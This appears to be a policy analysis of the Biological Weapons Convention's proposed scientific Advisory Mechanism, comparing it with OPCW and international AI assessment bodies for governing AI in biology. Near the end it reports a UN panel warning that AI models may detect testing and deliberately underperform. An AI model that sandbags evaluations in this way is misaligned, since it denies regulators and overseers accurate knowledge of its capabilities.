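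Meyer kept asking what would happen to an expert who lied, and whether the expert or the nominating government would be blamed. Germany acknowledged there would probably be no tangible consequences, and recalled that delegates had deleted earlier language on the subject. Poland and Panama pointed out that the chemical weapons treaty's advisory board already has a similar rule.

Russia's worry about false accusations is reasonable, but a declaration of interests seems especially useful for AI, because an expert may work for a company whose model the committee is assessing, or own its shares. That need not exclude the expert. As the American delegate observed, a person with no conflict of interest may also have less to contribute. But readers of the report would still want to know about the expert's ties to the company.

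### The link with Article X

The largest obstacle to the Advisory Mechanism is its link to the parallel mechanism on Article X, which has little to do with scientific advice. In August 2025 CBW Events judged that neither mechanism was likely to be adopted without the other. Drafters have reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other.

The Article X mechanism would run a programme of training, equipment and joint projects, paid for by a voluntary fund. A steering group of 20 countries would recommend which projects to fund. In August 2026 India reminded delegates that contributions were originally meant to be compulsory, and that supporters had given this up to gain consensus. The United States objected to language that would let the fund take money from sources other than States Parties. The Netherlands answered that it was unlikely to contribute itself if the European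 Union could not.

Trade restrictions are even harder to agree on. Some importing countries want to challenge governments that refuse to sell them biological equipment or materials, and to have the text address "unilateral coercive measures", essentially economic and trade sanctions. Exporting countries want to keep the right to decide for themselves whether a sale might help someone build a weapon. India, which helped lead the talks, described the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany as on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China as on the other.

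By the end of the August session, the two sides had agreed on one paragraph about restrictions on transfers, largely by recalling what earlier Review Conferences had accepted, though part of it remained open. They could not agree on a sentence about reporting on cooperation under Article X. The draft said that the body concerned "should" provide a report. The United States and Germany wanted "may", and Iran wanted "will".

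The link gives developing countries a reason to support scientific review, and it may be the only way to get both mechanisms adopted by a body in which any state can block a decision. But with the link, a dispute over export licences can stop governments from receiving advice about AI, even when they agree on all the text about the advice.

### The last scheduled session and the 2032 warning

On his last working day in Geneva, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 Review Conference, told delegates he was optimistic about December. But he warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding", and the States Parties would be back where they were in 2021. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events found it hard to see what the Tenth Review Conference could achieve if that happened, since many governments would not want to pay for four more years of talks.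 Some individual delegates were already wondering about another forum. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, has no equivalent of Article X and so would not require the same bargain.

When he opened the August session, Meyer warned that if the Tenth Review Conference merely started another process in 2027, the results would have to wait for the Eleventh, due in 2032. He therefore suggested that the final report identify measures the conference could put into effect immediately.

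The Advisory Mechanism is better placed than some other proposals because the draft report contains a decision that the Review Conference could adopt as it stands. For verification, the October 2025 draft instead proposes another working group, which would report to the Eleventh Review Conference. The Advisory Mechanism's first annual report could hardly reach governments before late 2028, six years after they decided to develop the mechanism, unless they hold a special conference sooner. Under the October 2025 draft, the mechanism's mandate would also need renewal at the following Review Conference, so a single government might be able to end it in 2032.

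The tenth session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. Governments had not yet agreed on the report and had five days to finish it. "I urge you to reach consensus on the report this week," António Guterres told delegates in a video message, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He wanted the Review Conference to receive the report in 2027 and governments to carry it out "without delay", with enough staff and money for both mechanisms. The annual Meeting of States Parties, which will set the dates of the Review Conference, was due to follow on 14 December.

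## What the experience offers to the governance of AI in biology

Specialists on the Convention have mostly looked outside it for review bodies to learn from. Revill and colleagues examined 20 such bodies in 2021, including those of NATO and the World Health Organization. On 20 and 21 August 2026, UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit held two discussions alongside the Working Group. UNIDIR (2026) reports that speakers at the first, which was about how to design the Advisory Mechanism, drew on the experience of the UN Secretary-General's scientific board and the board that advises on the chemical weapons treaty.

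Less of the literature starts from the Convention and applies it to AI. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by a British think tank, suggests that governance of AI in biology could draw on frameworks such as the Convention. It does not propose copying the five-yearly review, which some of the Convention's members have wanted to improve or replace since the 1980s. Lessons for AI have to come from the review's record and from bodies that do similar work in other ways.

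Three such bodies had reported on AI by late 2026. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the chemical weapons treaty, the Scientific Advisory Board's temporary working group on AI published its findings in *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026). The second body writes the International AI Safety Report, which surveys research on general-purpose AI for the governments that met at an AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023 (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The UN General Assembly created the third, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in 2025, and the panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two are not entirely separate sources of advice.

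| Body | Members | How often it reports | Evidence it uses | Latest main report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | 25 experts in a personal capacity; its AI group had 15, from 14 countries | After its sessions and before each five-yearly conference, with temporary groups in between | For the AI group, 26 presentations by staff, members and invited experts | AI group's report, March 2026 |
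| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD | Yearly, with two shorter updates in late 2025 | Existing research | Second edition, February 2026 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Yearly, with briefs on single topics in between | Existing research | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
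| Advisory Mechanism (draft) | One expert per State Party in the Review Group; up to 25 in the Reporting Committee | Yearly | What its experts know and what outsiders agree to share | None, as it does not yet exist |

### Assessment can run faster than decision

The Convention's scientific conclusions appeared in a declaration that every government had to accept, and in 2001 and 2022 there was no declaration. The International AI Safety Report avoids this problem because governments do not negotiate its text. Its *First key update* (2025) says that the experts have full discretion over the content and make no specific policy recommendations.

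Even so, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl found a yearly report too slow. The first edition came out in January 2025, and by October they were explaining, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, why they could not wait for the second. On 15 October they published an update on what AI could do, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), on safeguards, followed on 25 November. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), appeared in early February 2026. One of the main changes it describes is that developers had made models much better at mathematics, coding and science by letting them work through intermediate steps before answering. Someone who read only the first edition would have missed much of this.

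That makes four publications in about 13 months. Professional AI assessors already consider the yearly interval planned for the Advisory Mechanism too long.

The Convention's annual meetings produced more reports without more action, but they are a poor test of frequent reporting because they gave readers no assessment to act on. A better reason to be careful about speed is that new breakthroughs could distract advisers from older threats, a concern Forman and colleagues share with the Trieste participants. If a body issued an update on AI every few months and one on anthrax every few years, governments might conclude that AI was the greater danger when it was only changing faster. Short updates could therefore cover what has changed, and the full report could compare AI with older threats.

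### A review needs a way to start early

The OPCW began studying AI without waiting for a conference. In April 2024 its Director-General brought ten outside experts to The Hague. That July he announced a temporary working group, which the Scientific Advisory Board had recommended (OPCW, 2025). The group worked throughout 2025, meeting three times in person and, to keep up with the field, every two weeks online from March to November. The European Union and the United States helped pay for the work, and China hosted a meeting in Shanghai.

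The report came out in March 2026, 20 months after the announcement, which is only slightly less than the 23 months a government might have to wait under the Convention's draft calendar. The OPCW saved years because it could start before its next five-yearly conference, which is not due until 2028, but the study itself still took a long time. The group published summaries of its meetings while the study was under way. OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), for instance, is dated 2 December, about 11 weeks after the meeting ended.

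The group also concluded that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient" and asked the OPCW to keep monitoring AI. The experts the IAP gathered in Trieste in 2024 had made the same request for the Convention.

This arrangement would be hard to copy because the Convention has no Director-General, and under the draft any government could block a temporary working group. Some governments have reason to want that power, since a study of a technique can turn into an accusation against the country that leads in it.

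Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a study. For example, a request from 20 experts in the Review Group could automatically start a three-month study with a fixed budget. The study would cover only the technique and could not judge any country's compliance. This is easier to arrange for AI, because a national regulator or testing institute can start a study without asking 188 other governments.

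### Many members, few authors

The OPCW's board has 25 members for a treaty with nearly 200 parties. Members serve in a personal capacity for rotating terms, with an informal balance of regions and genders. At the August 2026 discussion, speakers credited this arrangement with helping the board remain independent and legitimate. The board assigned its work on AI to a smaller group, which included people from universities and the technology and chemical industries.

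The UN panel is similar in size. Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'*, reports that its 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates across 140 countries. Two are from the United States, two are from China, and others are from Russia, Iran, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They issued a report on a contentious subject within about a year of the panel's creation. They needed only "broad consensus", which helped because no member had to endorse every point. The Advisory Mechanism's bodies, by contrast, would have to reach consensus.

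The Convention also needs a Review Group of up to 189 people because a small panel leaves most countries without a member. The UN panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Governments that had no say in choosing the questions may see little reason to trust the answers. The large group does have drawbacks. It will struggle to write anything concise, as Forman and colleagues acknowledge, and a government can nominate an expert who knows little about AI.

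The large Review Group could choose the topics and leave the writing to the small Reporting Committee. Forman and colleagues suggest that Review Group members score possible topics from 1 to 5 on criteria such as urgency, maturity, potential for use in weapons and potential benefit. The Reporting Committee would then take up the highest-scoring topics. A new protein design tool might score high on urgency but low on maturity if nobody had yet made its designs work in a laboratory.

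They also suggest that when experts disagree, a report should explain what remains unsettled and how confident the experts are, without identifying who took which side. If it names the dissenters' countries, governments may judge the argument by which country it came from.

### Reviewers have to see the evidence

The Convention's review dealt with published biology for most of its history. A delegate in 1996 could read about genome research in journals. Much of the best evidence about AI models' biological abilities is harder to get. According to the UN panel, companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share.

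A few governments test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises the institute's findings on large language models released up to October 2025. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reported the institute's finding that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Treaty advisers need this sort of result because it distinguishes how well a model answers questions from how much it can help someone do.

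Even the British institute, one of the world's leading testing bodies, cannot count on seeing every model, because its access can depend on the choices of companies and foreign governments. In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, declined to submit its latest model for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). One critic quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth". A month later Washington dropped a request that American laboratories withhold new models from the institute, which restored the prospect of access to them, according to Linford's *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (2026).

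Most experts nominated by States Parties would probably see less than the institute does. A British nominee who worked there might know a model's test results but be unable to discuss them. A nominee from a country without a testing institute would have only the published reports. The description of the Review Group and the Reporting Committee includes no way for members to get around these limits.

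Companies and governments also have a good reason for keeping some results private. A detailed account of how a model helped plan the production of a virus could help someone produce one, and sharing it with experts from 189 countries would be reckless. But reviewers can often work from conclusions without knowing the methods behind them. RAND's Risk Index Observatory, presented at the August discussions, grades AI-enabled biological tools by risk. A testing institute could give a temporary working group its grade for a model, the type of test it used and its confidence in the result, while withholding the instructions the model produced. Reviewers could also run their own tests on open-weight models, which anyone can download, if someone paid for the computing.

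### Advice needs someone able to act on it

The OPCW group's report on AI contains 16 recommendations. Fifteen are tasks for the OPCW or its staff, such as hiring data scientists, listing the signs of AI misuse and using AI to help process governments' declarations about their chemicals. Only one is for governments, which would work with the staff on a scheme to pair countries that are advanced in AI with countries that are newer to it.

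The Convention has nobody to give such a list to. Even after the expansion in the draft, its secretariat would have only seven people. The OPCW's Director-General also responds in writing to the board's reports, explaining which findings matter for current decisions. Forman and colleagues suggest that a respected official from UNODA could do this for the Convention. That would cost little and be worthwhile, though the official could not carry out the advice.

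Some bodies in AI governance can act quickly. In summer 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit a new model, GPT-5.6, to "trusted partners" while officials assessed it, and the public release followed on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). The government had earlier restricted two Anthropic models over their cyber capabilities, then lifted the restrictions. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls this approach volatile. The power to act on advice is therefore not enough. Companies and other governments also need to know which findings will lead to a restriction and which will end it.

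How a rule is written affects how often it needs scientific advice. The Convention's ban on hostile purposes has lasted 50 years without amendment, while a technical threshold can go out of date in a few years. In October 2023 an American executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ computing operations. A threshold like this starts to miss dangerous models once developers can get the same ability with less computing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before it was clear how long the threshold would stay useful.

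Rules based on a number are easier for officials to check than rules based on purpose, which is often invisible from outside. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both kinds of rule. It bans any toxic chemical intended for hostile purposes, and also lists particular chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors can check. A rule for AI could likewise ban the use of any model to develop a biological weapon and set thresholds for which models need testing. Scientific advisers would regularly revise the thresholds but not the ban. A government would still need staff to run the tests and the legal power to stop a release.

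### How advice reaches a decision

In CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026), Richard Guthrie writes that the process of giving science advice is "rather messy", whereas many delegates seem to imagine that officials ask a question, experts answer it and officials act. The wording of a question can shape the answer, and experts may know something important that the people asking do not. The exercise can fail if the experts cannot explain it to them. Guthrie worries that detailed reporting rules, agreed before the Advisory Mechanism has done any work, could make its advice less useful.

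Suppose a government asks whether an AI model can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium. The answer may be yes, but textbooks can explain it too. If the government instead asks how much more a novice can do with the model than with textbooks and a search engine, the experts need a different study and may reach a less alarming conclusion. An expert would immediately see the problem with the first question, but a committee that must answer the questions it is given might spend a year on it.

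Forman and colleagues propose that the mechanism's chairs comment on requests before work begins, and that governments explain how they plan to use the answer. Advice can also have unplanned effects. In 2016 the OPCW's board answered a narrow question about the structure of certain molecules, and the United Kingdom later changed how it applied the chemical weapons treaty at home.

### Review without verification

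Some of the doubters in UNIDIR's 2021 survey thought a science review made little sense without a way to verify compliance, and there is a serious argument for this view. Advisers might establish that AI can help design a toxin without learning whether any government is designing one. If governments cannot check on one another, a vivid report about new possibilities may only make them more suspicious. The Convention has no inspectors, whereas the OPCW's board can direct much of its advice on AI to inspectors, who can use AI to analyse samples or spot inconsistencies in declarations.

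Review achieves less without verification, but a country can still use good advice at home. Research can also help governments work out what verification would involve. At the second August discussion, King's College London and VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in checking treaties, presented a method borrowed from nuclear inspections. They traced the steps from obtaining an agent to making a weapon and identified what an outsider could observe. Comparing this with the information that governments already share exposed practical gaps. Researchers in Hamburg described using AI to detect when someone has substituted a different bacterial strain in an industrial process, without revealing the company's confidential details.

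The UN panel warns that AI models may understand when they are being tested and perform worse on purpose. This is a problem for governments that want to verify claims about AI, and one that biologists do not face when they test bacteria. Reviewers should therefore be wary of a single reassuring result, even when they have full access to the model.

### Where the analogy fails

The Convention binds states, but companies build most advanced AI models. Each State Party must apply the ban to its own companies and laboratories through national law, and rules on AI models would also need national laws unless companies accepted them voluntarily. For AI, however, far fewer governments matter at the start. The UN panel reports that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Those two governments could do a great deal without the consent of the other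 187 States Parties, though agreement among the rest would achieve much less if either refused.

A ban on a purpose is also simplest when almost nobody defends that purpose, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, so governments have to decide how much to inconvenience legitimate users to stop a few dangerous ones. The Convention's reviewers rarely faced that question because they examined whether science affected the treaty and did not license products.

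In one respect AI is easier to control than the biology that the Convention reviews. Nobody can withdraw a published discovery, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it within hours. Advice that arrives a month after release can still be useful for such a model. It is much less useful for an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded it can keep their copies and remove its safeguards.

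The new AI bodies also cannot simply take over the Convention's scientific work. The General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military matters, and the panel considers malicious uses of biology outside its mandate insofar as they concern the military domain. It can examine how AI might help a criminal make a toxin, but the Convention would have to address an army's use of the same tool.
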